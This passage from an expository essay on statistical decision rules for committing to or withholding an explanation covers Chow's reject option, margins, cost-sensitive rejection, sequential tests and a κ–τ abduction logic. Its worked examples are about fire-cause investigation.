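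According to Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, Chow's rule is optimal in that it abstains as rarely as possible for a given error rate. Suppose a different rule endorses an explanation with probability 0.70 in one case but withholds an explanation with probability 0.75 in another. Swapping the two decisions keeps the number of endorsements the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.05. Only a rule that endorses the most probable top explanations, as Chow's does, cannot be improved by such a swap.

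Chow also found a relationship between errors and abstentions. Let $r(t)$ be the share of all cases in which the system abstains at a threshold of $1-t$, and $e(t)$ the share in which it commits and is wrong. Then

$$e(t)=\int_0^t r(s)\,ds - t\,r(t)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which answers were correct. If the probabilities are calibrated, an investigator can therefore estimate the error rate from fires whose causes nobody established. Suppose four leaders have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.80. The integral is 0.125 and $t\,r(t)$ is 0.05, so $e$ is 0.075. Adding the chances of error in the three commitments, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and dividing by four gives the same answer. This estimate can't replace checking against known causes, because it assumes the calibration that such a check would test.

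The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when $c$ is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.80. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision.

### When a margin adds nothing

A leader with a probability of at least $T$ leaves no more than $1-T$ for all its rivals together. Even if one rival has all of that, the lead is at least

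$$T-(1-T)=2T-1$$

A threshold $T$ above 0.5 guarantees a lead of at least $2T-1$, so a threshold of 0.90 guarantees a lead of at least 0.80. A required lead changes a decision only if it is larger than $2T-1$. An investigator who wants a lead of 0.20 already gets it with any threshold of 0.60 or more.

The guarantee is much weaker in the other direction. If the leader is at least $d$ ahead of each of its $n-1$ rivals, its probability can still be as low as

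$$\frac{1+(n-1)d}{n}$$

If the top explanation must lead the runner-up by 0.20, its probability must be at least 0.60 when there are two explanations, 0.47 when there are three and 0.28 when there are ten. A margin and a threshold are the same test only when there are two explanations.

Suppose one fire has two possible causes, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and another has ten, one at 0.55 and nine at 0.05 each. Endorsing the leading cause is wrong 45% of the time for both fires, but the lead is 0.10 for the first and 0.50 for the second. A rule that requires only a margin of 0.20 would therefore allow a finding for the second fire and not the first, even though the risk of error is the same.

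The lead is still useful for deciding what to do next. In the two-cause fire, a test that rules out the rival leaves only one cause. In the ten-cause fire, ruling out one rival raises the leader only from 0.55 to 0.58, so the investigator should look for a test that bears on many causes at once.

Engineers have nevertheless proposed rules based on differences and ratios. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, trace the difference rule to Horiuchi and the ratio rule to earlier work by Frélicot and Dubuisson. They acknowledge that the ratio rule no longer minimises the expected Bayesian risk, the average cost that Chow's rule minimises. So anyone who adds a margin to a sound threshold needs a reason that Chow's assumptions exclude, such as noisy scores or unequal costs.

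### Noisy scores

Suppose the model scores arson at 0.48 and an electrical fault at 0.46, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}=0.071$. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that arson really scores higher, the investigator therefore needs a lead of

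$$1.645 \times 0.071 \approx 0.12$$

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, normal, average zero, and have a known size. Independence is the weakest assumption, because scores that sum to one can't vary independently. With only two explanations, an error that raises one score by 0.05 lowers the other by 0.05, so the required lead rises to 0.16. With three explanations whose errors are equally large and equally correlated, the required lead is 0.14. But if a misleading photograph raises the scores for arson and an electrical fault together, most of the error cancels in the difference between them, and a smaller lead is enough.

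Averaging repeated runs reduces the random part of the error. Four independent runs halve the required lead to 0.06. The investigator would need about 34 runs to confirm a lead of 0.02, and would then know only that the model tends to score arson slightly higher. If the model makes the same error about the burn patterns in every run, averaging won't remove it.

Noise also affects the threshold. A leader whose underlying probability is 0.76 can score 0.82 by luck. To be 95% confident that the underlying probability is above 0.80, the investigator would have to require a score of about 0.88. A leader with that score is at least 0.76 ahead of the runner-up, so the margin is again redundant. Noise therefore justifies a margin mainly where the threshold is low, or where the scores are marks or votes that don't translate into probabilities.

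Systematic errors in the probabilities call for a separate threshold for each class, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) propose in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They show that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. In their illustration, the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other wherever the two overlap. A single threshold then accepts cases of the overrated class that the system should reject, and rejects cases of the underrated class that it should accept. With separate thresholds, if a model overrates arson, only arson's threshold goes up.

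They tested this on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. The five classes were sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. With both classifiers they tried, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. But they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for the comparison, and five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a data set better than one can. They proved only that some set of separate thresholds does at least as well as a single one, which must be true because the five can all be set to the same value.

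Hendrickx and colleagues describe an alternative to separate thresholds, which is to correct the scores so that one threshold works everywhere. They warn that separate thresholds require more data. Few fire services will have enough solved cases to set a reliable threshold for self-heating.

### Errors that cost different amounts

Chow's simplest case treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose instead that confusing one kind of accident with another carries a loss of 1, because the insurer pays either way. Calling arson an accident carries a loss of 20, because the arsonist may do it again. Calling an accident arson carries a loss of 50, and leaving the file open carries a loss of 1.

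The expected cost of each report is then the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by the probability of the true cause concerned:

| Electrical / arson / self-heating | Lead | Report electrical fault | Report arson | Report self-heating | Report undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.65 | 3.05 | 42.50 | 3.80 | 1 |
| 0.80 / 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 49.00 | 1.20 | 1 |

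When arson is at 0.15, the investigator should withhold judgement, because the expected loss from reporting an electrical fault is $20 \times 0.15 + 1 \times 0.05 = 3.05$. When arson is at 0.02, the expected loss is only 0.58, so the investigator should report the fault. The electrical fault's lead over the runner-up is larger in the first case, so no minimum lead would give the right decision in both. A threshold on the leading explanation's probability would also fail, because that probability is 0.80 in both cases.

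With these losses, the investigator may report an electrical fault only if twenty times the probability of arson, plus the probability of self-heating, is less than 1. If the probability of an electrical fault is 0.80, the probability of arson has to be below about 0.04. Self-heating matters much less. If the probabilities are 0.55 for an electrical fault, 0.01 for arson and 0.44 for self-heating, reporting an electrical fault still has the lowest expected loss, 0.64, despite a lead of only 0.11. The investigator therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of each rival explanation, with strict limits for the dangerous ones. Physicians do something similar when they rule out a heart attack before treating a patient for indigestion.

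*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any table of losses. The decision-maker should commit to the answer with the lowest expected loss if that loss is below the loss from abstaining, and abstain if it is above. This answer need not be the most probable explanation. In the example with arson at 0.02, if leaving the file open carried a loss of 10 and calling arson an accident a loss of 5,000, arson would be the cause with the lowest expected loss, at 49, although it is the least probable of the three. The investigator should withhold judgement, because 10 is less than 49, but a system that could not abstain would accuse the owner.

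### What an unlisted explanation does to the leader

None of this gives the plausibility floor a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Bayesian comparisons of hypotheses depend on the ratios of their likelihoods (the probabilities they give the evidence), not on the individual values. If the list is certain to contain the truth, a low likelihood for the leader doesn't matter. Suppose instructors start a practice fire by one of three known methods, and the traces would be unusual for any of them. A trainee who calculates a probability of 0.85 for one method should still be 85% confident in it.

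A real fire might have a cause that nobody listed. Suppose arson, an electrical fault and self-heating each have a prior probability (the probability before the investigator sees the evidence) of 0.33. A roofer's torch, which the investigator left off the list, has the remaining 0.01. The likelihood of the evidence is 0.1 if the torch caused the fire, but only 0.00085 if arson did, and lower still for the other two listed causes.

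| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability, torch left out | Probability, torch included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arson | 0.33 | 0.00085 | 0.000281 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| electrical fault | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| self-heating | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.000017 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| roofer's torch | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001000 | not listed | 0.75 |

The torch, which started with a probability of one in a hundred, lowers the probability of arson from 0.85 to about 0.21. Even if the torch had started at one in a thousand, with the other 0.999 shared equally among the listed causes, arson would end at 0.65, below a threshold of 0.80.

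If the evidence had been a hundred times more likely under each of the listed causes, their probabilities without the torch would still be 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Including the torch would lower the probability of arson only to 0.825. The argument for a floor is that an improbable unlisted cause can lower the leader's probability only a little when the leader fits the evidence well, but can reduce it almost to zero when the leader fits badly.

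The floor therefore depends on rival explanations more than it appears to, because it substitutes for a comparison with one that nobody has written down. How high to set it depends on how likely it is that the list omits the true explanation, and on how much better that explanation could fit. The likelihood of 0.00085 is alarming only because another explanation could plausibly have reached 0.1.

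### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson built this distinction into a decision rule in 1993. They called Chow's kind of abstention ambiguity rejection, since it happens when the case could belong to more than one known class. To this they added distance rejection, for a case so far from all the known examples that it probably belongs to none of the classes. As Boatas and colleagues present the rule, the system calculates the overall density of the evidence under the known classes,

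$$f(x)=\sum_i P(\omega_i)\,f(x\mid\omega_i)$$

where $P(\omega_i)$ is the prior probability of class $i$ and $f(x\mid\omega_i)$ is the density of the evidence $x$ in that class. It makes a distance rejection if $f(x)$ is below a cutoff $C_D$. This density is the total by which the investigator divides to make the probabilities sum to one, so distance rejection uses the very number that the division removes.

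Adding "unknown" as another class fails for much the same reason as adding "none of the above". Dalitz points out that the training data contain no unknown cases from which to estimate how they are distributed. His example comes from a Greek chant book of 1847 in which some printed signs are broken. A classifier given a fragment of a broken sign still has to divide all its probability among the complete signs.

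However, a density cutoff also involves a guess about unknown cases. Boatas and colleagues show that, within a chosen region, the cutoff has the same effect as adding a class whose members are spread evenly over the region. If that class has a prior probability of $\pi$ and the region has volume $V$, the cutoff is

$$C_D=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1}{V}$$

Below this density, "something else" is more probable than all the known classes together. With $\pi$ at 0.01 and $1/V$ at 0.1, as for the torch, the cutoff is about 0.001. The density of the evidence under the three listed causes is 0.00033, so the rule rejects all three. Anyone who sets a floor this way has assumed a prior for the unlisted cause, and it would be better to state that prior explicitly.

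Distance rejection differs from a floor on the leader's own fit because it also depends on the prior. Suppose an investigator adds a far-fetched story to the list. It has a prior of 0.0005 but fits every trace perfectly, with a likelihood of 1, while the other causes have likelihoods near zero. The story would pass any floor on fit and have a probability close to 1 among the listed causes. But the density would be only about 0.0005, which is below the cutoff, so distance rejection would block it. This seems right, because a story may fit perfectly only because someone invented it to do so.

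Boatas and colleagues applied such a rule to catalytic converters. They wanted a car to detect when its converter had aged enough to push emissions over the legal limit. They had measurements from only a fresh converter and one aged to the limit, because producing others would have cost too much. They set the penalty for ambiguity rejection at 0.3, so the system committed to an answer only when its probability exceeded 0.7, and they set the density cutoff at 0.02.

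A half-aged converter resembles neither example, so ordinary distance rejection would only label it unknown. The paper therefore defines two regions for unfamiliar readings. A reading just short of the worn-out converter's probably means the converter is still good, and a reading beyond it probably means the converter is in even worse condition. Fire investigators could use a similar method, since traces that fit no listed cause may still indicate where the fire began. However, the evidence for the method is thin. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, and itself says that a uniform distribution is the wrong one for the new classes.

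Hendrickx and colleagues describe a common shortcut that uses only the scores. It treats a case as ambiguous if the top two scores are close, and as novel if the top score is low. This is risky when the scores sum to one. In the torch example, the top score is 0.85, which looks neither ambiguous nor novel, while a top score of 0.10 among ten familiar causes may reflect only ambiguity.

If the investigator only needs to know whether to withhold, the order of the tests doesn't matter, since failing any one of them is enough. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that an investigator who also wants to report the reason has to choose the order carefully, because a case can be both novel and close to a boundary. It makes sense to test the floor first, because if none of the listed causes fits, a report of "arson or electrical fault" would send people to look in the wrong place.

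### Returning several explanations

Chow's rule gives either one answer or none. Ha (1997), in *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, allowed the system to return any set of classes, and charged it for errors and for the number of classes returned. If leaving out the true explanation costs 1 and each explanation in the report costs $t$, the expected cost of reporting a set $K$ of $|K|$ explanations is

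$$\Big(1-\sum_{i\in K}p_i\Big)+t\,|K| \;=\; 1-\sum_{i\in K}(p_i-t)$$

Including an explanation lowers the expected loss exactly when its probability is above $t$. Ha's rule is therefore to report every explanation whose probability is above $t$, or the most probable one if none qualifies. With $t$ at 0.10, probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 give "arson or electrical fault", and probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 give "arson".

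Levi's rule from *Gambling with Truth* has the same form, with $q/n$ in place of $t$, though Levi was asking what a scientist should believe and Ha was working on pattern recognition. *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR* (Ha, 1997) tested Ha's rule on handwritten numerals from databases of the US standards institute NIST, using a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The rule balanced the error rate against the average number of classes better than two rules of thumb.

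The rule can work badly when no cause has a probability above $t$. Suppose ten causes each have a probability of 0.10 and $t$ is 0.15. The rule picks one and reports it alone, with a 90% chance of error. This is correct under Ha's costs, because each further name adds more cost than it removes, but no investigator would want it. An option to report "undetermined" at a fixed cost would prevent this.

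Le Capitaine and Frélicot also note that Ha's rule can produce counterintuitive results because the probabilities have to sum to one. For example, with $t$ at 0.20 and probabilities of 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19, it keeps the second cause and drops the third, though they are almost equally probable. Horiuchi's rule instead goes down the ranking and stops at the first sufficiently large gap. With a required gap of 0.30, it would report only the leader. This is another separation margin, with the usual weakness. It treats the two rivals alike, but its single answer is wrong 40% of the time, while Ha's pair would be wrong 19% of the time.

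*An Optimum Class-Rejective Decision Rule and Its Evaluation* instead proposes discarding the classes that cannot be true, because people often reason this way about diseases and suspects. With either approach, some of the possible sets will be useless to the reader. The general framework in *Optimal Decision Rule with Class-Selective Rejection and Performance Constraints* lets the designer specify which sets the system may return. For a fire report, these might be the three single causes, plus "accident" and "undetermined". The designer could leave out "arson or self-heating", since it would tell the insurer almost nothing.

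### Choosing the costs

All of these rules require costs, and the usual objection is that nobody knows them. Dalitz says that they are often hard to quantify and so to some extent arbitrary. Franc and colleagues add that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units. A man could lose his business over a false finding of arson, while an open file takes hours of work and delays an insurance payment.

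A rough estimate of how many times worse a wrong finding is than an open file is often enough. If the leader has a probability of 0.97, committing is right unless a wrong finding is more than 33 times as bad. At 0.55, committing is right only if a wrong finding is less than 2.2 times as bad. People who cannot agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it lies between 5 and 15, and they can then withhold judgement whenever the leader is below 0.80 and commit whenever it is above about 0.93.

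Past cases can replace the probabilities if the scores are poorly calibrated. In the invented record of 100 fires described earlier, 21 leading explanations were wrong. Each row below shows what a threshold would have led to, and the range of ratios for which it would have been the cheapest of these five policies:

| Threshold | Wrong findings | Open files | Cheapest if one wrong finding is as bad as |
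|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21 | 0 | fewer than 2 open files |
| 0.60 | 11 | 20 | 2 to 3.3 open files |
| 0.80 | 5 | 40 | 3.3 to 6.7 open files |
| 0.90 | 2 | 60 | 6.7 to 20 open files |
| withhold always | 0 | 100 | more than 20 open files |

For example, a threshold of 0.90 leaves twenty extra files open and avoids three wrong findings, which gives the figure of 6.7 (20 ÷ 3).

An organisation can also set a target instead of a cost. It might ask for as many findings as possible with no more than 10% of them wrong, or for the fewest errors while reaching a finding in at least 80% of cases. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to commit when the expected loss is below a cutoff and abstain when it is above. They differ only in how they set the cutoff, and sometimes in needing a random choice for cases that fall exactly on it. (Conformal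 methods use past cases to set a cutoff with a guarantee attached.)

Setting a target, such as a limit on abstentions, reduces the information needed about costs. *MOBA* (2019) compares several abstention models for problems with two classes. One requires the costs of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, while a model by Pietraszek limits the abstentions and needs only the costs of wrong answers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces the costs with two limits on rejection rates.

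But setting a target still involves a value judgement. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that, for two classes, the best rule under a cap on abstentions is also the best rule for some fixed penalty for abstaining. So a manager who sets a cap also decides, perhaps without realising it, how bad an abstention is compared with a false finding. In the record of 100 fires, a manager who insisted on findings in at least 80 cases would get a threshold of 0.60. That is the best policy in the table only if a false finding is no worse than 3.3 open files. The manager might reconsider after seeing that ratio, since a false finding could be one of arson.

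## Rules that keep the question open while evidence arrives

Chow's rule covers a single decision on evidence already collected. If a laboratory is still sending results, the investigator can decide after each one whether to report a cause or wait for the next. A rule for this situation has to specify when to stop waiting as well as what to report.

### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, the standard rule for choosing between two hypotheses. After each observation, the investigator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence so far is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The investigator reports the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper limit, and the second if it falls to a lower limit. Otherwise the investigator takes another observation.

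The limits come from the error rates that the investigator will tolerate. Suppose the hypotheses are an electrical fault and arson, and the upper limit is $A$. Every sequence of results that ends in a report of a fault is at least $A$ times as probable if a fault caused the fire as it is if arson did. The chance of reporting a fault correctly is therefore at least $A$ times the chance of reporting one by mistake. With both error rates set at 5%, Wald's formula gives

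$$A=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19$$

and a lower limit of 1/19. This keeps each error rate to at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The true rates are usually lower, because the last observation tends to carry the ratio past the limit.

In this invented example, a laboratory examines fragments of wire from the warehouse one at a time. A fragment tests positive with probability 0.75 if an electrical fault started the fire and 0.25 if arson did, so each positive result multiplies the ratio by 3 and each negative result divides it by 3. If the results are positive, negative, positive, positive and positive, the ratio goes 3, 1, 3, 9, 27. The fifth result takes the ratio past 19, so the investigator stops testing and reports an electrical fault.

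Here the investigator stops when one kind of result is three ahead of the other. That takes 5.6 fragments on average, and the report is wrong one time in 28. An investigator who had to choose the number of fragments in advance would need nine to bring the error rate below 5%.

These error rates give the chance of a wrong report when the fire had a particular cause, such as arson. They are easily mistaken for the share of reports that are wrong. If one fire in ten is electrical and the other nine are arson, a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability of an electrical fault to only 0.68. With equal prior probabilities, the same ratio raises it to 0.95, and Wald's test is a commitment threshold of 0.95 that the investigator checks after every result.

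Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Fragments of the same cable, burnt in the same corner, would not be independent, and five of them might provide little more evidence than one. In *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) report that the test is still close to the best possible for many kinds of dependent data when the error rates are small. But the investigator would have to model the dependence correctly.

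The proof also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. Suppose a roofer's torch started the fire and left half the fragments positive. The count is then equally likely to rise or fall with each fragment, and takes nine fragments on average to get three ahead in either direction. The investigator then wrongly reports arson or an electrical fault. The wait is longer than usual, but the rule doesn't count a long wait as a reason to doubt the list of hypotheses. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) adds that no single test minimises the expected number of observations for every possible state of the world, because the best design depends on which state the designer has in mind.

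### More than two hypotheses

With more than two hypotheses, the investigator can run Wald's test on every pair at once, collecting evidence until one hypothesis leads each of its rivals by the ratio required for that pair. These ratios serve as separation margins. Lorden analysed this version of the test in 1977.

A fixed ratio gives less protection when the list of hypotheses is longer. With equal priors, a ratio of 19 over every rival guarantees the leading hypothesis a probability of at least 0.95 with one rival, but only 0.68 with nine. *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009) describes a version that avoids this problem by applying the threshold to the leading hypothesis's probability.

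The closest rival largely determines how long the investigator waits. For small error rates, *Sequential multiple testing with multiple hypotheses and prior information* (2026) gives the expected number of observations when hypothesis $i$ is true as approximately

$$\max_{j\neq i}\frac{|\log \alpha_{ji}|}{I_{ij}}$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the tolerated chance of reporting $i$ when $j$ is true, and $I_{ij}$ is the average amount by which one observation raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of $i$ over $j$. Suppose the warehouse list also includes lightning, which damages wiring too and makes 60% of fragments positive. If the cause was an electrical fault, each fragment adds 0.55 on average against arson but only 0.05 against lightning. At a 5% error rate, separating the fault from arson takes about five or six fragments, and separating it from lightning takes about 60. It would be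 quicker to look up the weather records.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that this test is not strictly the best one for three or more hypotheses. Lorden proved that, with carefully adjusted limits, its expected number of observations exceeds the minimum by an amount that approaches zero as the error rates do. The gap can matter at ordinary error rates. *Optimal Sequential Multi-class Diagnosis* (2015) compared the test with the best policy in simulations and found that the test can wait too long when the best policy would stop almost at once.

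### Bechhofer's indifference zone

Wald's test compares hypotheses that each assign a known probability to the evidence. An analyst who asks a model to score several explanations may have only noisy scores, and wants to know which explanation the model would rank first if the scoring were repeated indefinitely. Statisticians developed methods for this kind of problem to choose among crop varieties and drugs.

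With a fixed number of trials, nobody can guarantee the right choice if the leading options may be arbitrarily close. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) explain in *Review on Ranking and Selection* that the chance of picking a given option changes smoothly as its true average changes. It therefore cannot jump from at most 5% when the option is barely second to at least 95% when it is barely the best, as a 95% guarantee would require.

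In 1954 Robert Bechhofer restricted the guarantee instead. The analyst names the smallest lead worth detecting, $\delta$, and the procedure promises a correct choice with a stated probability whenever the best option truly leads by more than that. Smaller leads fall in the indifference zone, where the promise lapses. If all the marks have the same known standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of trials needed for each option is

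$$n=\frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

rounded up, where $h$ depends on the number of options and the chosen guarantee.

Suppose a model scores each of three causes from 0 to 100 in separate runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a 95% guarantee, $h$ is 1.92.

| Smallest lead covered by the guarantee | Runs needed for each cause |
|---|---|
| 10 marks | 2 |
| 5 marks | 8 |
| 2 marks | 46 |
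| 1 mark | 184 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The same is true of Wald's test when it compares two averages, because the information in each observation is proportional to the square of the distance between the averages.

Bechhofer's procedure selects whichever option has the highest average after the planned runs, even if it leads by only a hundredth of a mark. Its $\delta$ is an assumed lead in the true averages, not a separation margin that the observed averages must meet. An analyst who wants to withhold judgement when the observed lead is small must add a separate rule.

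Ignoring small differences also works better for choosing crops than for choosing explanations. If two varieties of wheat differ by less than the farmer cares about, either is a good choice, and Hong and colleagues describe procedures that guarantee only the selection of one of the good options. But two explanations of a fire can score almost equally even if one is true and the other false, so an analyst has the most reason to withhold judgement when the scores are nearly tied.

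Sequential versions save runs when the lead turns out to be large. Edward Paulson's version drops an option once its total falls too far behind another's, and the permitted gap shrinks with every run. With the three causes above, a $\delta$ of 2 and one choice of settings, the permitted gap is about 92 marks minus one for each completed run. If the best cause truly leads both others by 10 marks, it typically wins after about nine runs, compared with Bechhofer's 46. If the causes are almost tied, the procedure can take up to 93 runs, after which a cause must be selected.

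Hong and colleagues also describe a 2016 procedure that needs no $\delta$. It guarantees the correct choice however small the lead, because it sets no limit on the number of runs, but it could run for ever if two options are exactly tied.

### The cost of delay

Every further test costs money and takes time. Meanwhile, the owner of the warehouse cannot rebuild, the insurer holds back the payment, and rain gets into the evidence. Statisticians usually treat this as a fixed cost per observation and add it to the loss from a wrong report.

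In the wire example, suppose positive results are two ahead and the two causes started out equally probable. The odds are 9 to 1 for an electrical fault, so an investigator who stops now will be wrong 10% of the time. Continuing until one kind of result is three ahead would cut this to 3.6% but take 2.4 more fragments on average. Continuing is worthwhile if a wrong report costs more than about 37 times as much as testing a fragment.

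Bartroff and Tartakovsky give the general result for several hypotheses. When observations are cheap compared with mistakes, a nearly optimal investigator reports hypothesis $i$ once its likelihood ratio over every rival $j$ reaches

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i}\times\frac{L_{ji}}{c}\times \ell_{ij}$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the prior probabilities, $L_{ji}$ is the loss from reporting $i$ when $j$ is true, and $c$ is the loss added by each observation. The factor $\ell_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, corrects for the ratio's tendency to overshoot the limit.

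This gives each rival its own margin. The losses used earlier were 50 for calling an accident arson, 20 for calling arson an accident and 1 for confusing two kinds of accident. With equal priors, a loss of 0.1 per test and no correction, arson needs a ratio of 500 over each accidental cause. An electrical fault needs a ratio of 200 over arson but only 10 over self-heating.

The formula assumes that the investigator will eventually name a cause. A real investigator can also close the case as undetermined, which makes sense when the next test would cost more than it is likely to save. Delay may also do more harm as time passes, such as when a security company is about to overwrite its camera footage.

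### The κ–τ logic

These tests require explanations to exclude one another and to assign definite probabilities to the evidence. Remo Pareschi's *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (August 2026) drops both requirements. It is the most explicit recent attempt to combine a commitment threshold, a separation margin and a floor in one definition.

Each hypothesis has a plausibility weight between 0 and 1, meant to express how well it explains the evidence. The weights need not sum to 1, so two competing hypotheses can both score 0.8. Each pair of hypotheses also has an interaction value, κ (kappa), between −1 and 1, which is positive if the two fit together as parts of one account and negative if they conflict.

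Hypotheses can combine. If two of them have weights $a$ and $b$, their combination scores

$$\max(a,b)+\lambda\,\kappa\,a\,b$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor of at most 1. A combination of compatible hypotheses therefore scores higher than either part. For interactions between combinations, the logic averages κ over all pairs of their parts.

The logic uses the same two cutoffs as *Analytic Abduction*, here called the activation floor ε and the commitment threshold τ. A hypothesis whose weight reaches ε but not τ is plausible but suspended. Pareschi treats suspension as a proper result of reasoning, and people may prepare for a suspended hypothesis without endorsing it. New evidence adds to or subtracts from the hypothesis's weight, depending on how reliable the evidence is and how well it fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis may then leave suspension.

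Reaching τ is necessary for commitment but not sufficient. Under Definition 6.3 in the paper, the leader must also be far enough ahead of every active rival, meaning every hypothesis that scores at least ε and has a negative interaction with the leader. For a leader $\varphi$ and a rival $\psi$ with scores $s$, the condition is

$$s(\varphi)-s(\psi)\ \ge\ \delta(\tau,\,-\kappa^*)$$

where $\kappa^*$ is the interaction between them. The required margin $\delta$ may not fall as τ or the incompatibility rises, and it approaches zero as the incompatibility does. Compatible hypotheses require no margin, because they can be true together.

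Pareschi illustrates this with an invented epidemic. Experts consider four places where most transmission might happen, which are transport hubs (0.45), workplaces (0.42), schools (0.40) and mass events (0.35). The threshold is 0.85, the floor is 0.25, and λ is 1. Transport hubs and workplaces have an interaction of 0.6, so their combination starts ahead of all four. Three batches of evidence then raise both its parts:

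| Stage | Transport hubs | Workplaces | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.5634 |
| after batch 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.6698 |
| after batch 2 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.7679 |
| after batch 3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.9016 |

The combination passes 0.85 only after the third batch. Schools conflict with transport hubs (−0.4) and with workplaces (−0.2), so their interaction with the combination is −0.3. The example sets the margin at half of τ times the incompatibility, which is $0.5 \times 0.85 \times 0.3 = 0.1275$. Mass events interact slightly positively with the combination, so they require no margin.

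| Score of schools | Lead of the combination | Required lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.5016 | 0.1275 | commit |
| 0.80 | 0.1016 | 0.1275 | withhold |

The case with schools at 0.80 is closer than Pareschi's discussion suggests. The definition also counts combinations as rivals, and schools combined with mass events would score 0.884. That is above the threshold and only 0.018 behind the leader, so it would also block commitment.

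### How well the κ–τ margin works

Weights that need not sum to 1 can all stay below τ when every explanation on the list is poor, just as the p-values described earlier can all be low. The threshold can therefore serve as a plausibility floor, provided that the weights measure how well each explanation fits.

The meaning of a score of 0.9016 is less clear. If the weights were probabilities, the chance that transport hubs and workplaces both matter could not exceed 0.61, the lower of the two weights. The combination passes the threshold because of a bonus of 0.2416, which depends on the experts setting the interaction at 0.6. If they had set it at 0.47, the combination would have scored 0.849 and remained suspended. Pareschi answers that weights measure explanatory strength, not belief. But a health department that closes stations needs to know how often explanations scoring 0.90 turn out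 to be true.

The paper reports that earlier systems estimated weights and interactions from the geometry of neural text embeddings, which represent sentences as points in space. It acknowledges that nobody has yet calibrated these estimates against outcomes. The threshold of 0.85 and the factor of one half in the margin are also illustrative, and the paper states that the logic contains no losses or penalties for delay from which to derive them.

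The κ–τ rule also sets the margin by how strongly two explanations conflict, not by how much harm confusing them would do. An electrical fault and self-heating may conflict strongly as explanations of a fire, yet confusing them does little harm if the insurer pays either way. The κ–τ rule would require a wide margin there, while the rule based on losses would require a narrow one. Noise in the scores doesn't affect the margin either. A rival with an interaction of −0.1 needs to be only 0.0425 behind, although independent errors of 0.05 in each score would justify a margin of 0.12.

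Pareschi argues that without a margin, a tiny change in the scores could switch the commitment from one explanation to its rival. That is a fair worry when two incompatible explanations score 0.86 and 0.84, and a margin of 0.1275 removes it. But the margin also creates a new boundary. If the leader scores 0.90, the rule permits commitment when the rival scores 0.77 but not when it scores 0.78, so a small error can switch the result between committing and waiting. This is usually better than switching between rivals, because waiting can be corrected later, but the advantage is smaller when delay is dangerous.

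The order of the evidence can matter too, because the updating rule caps weights at 1. Suppose a hypothesis at 0.90 receives two items of evidence, worth +0.20 and −0.20. If the favourable item comes first, the weight rises to 1 and then falls to 0.80, below the threshold. If the unfavourable item comes first, the weight falls to 0.70 and then returns to 0.90, above the threshold. The same two items lead to different decisions, a fault that Pareschi attributes to rules without a margin. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer in either order.

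The activation floor has very little effect on commitments. A leader must score at least $\tau$ to qualify, so it is more than $\tau-\varepsilon$ ahead of any rival below the floor $\varepsilon$. Ignoring that rival matters only if the required margin can exceed $\tau-\varepsilon$. In the epidemic example, this gap is 0.60, while the margin required over a completely incompatible rival is only 0.425. Deleting the floor there would not change any commitments, although it would change which hypotheses people call plausible.

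### The Bayesian objection

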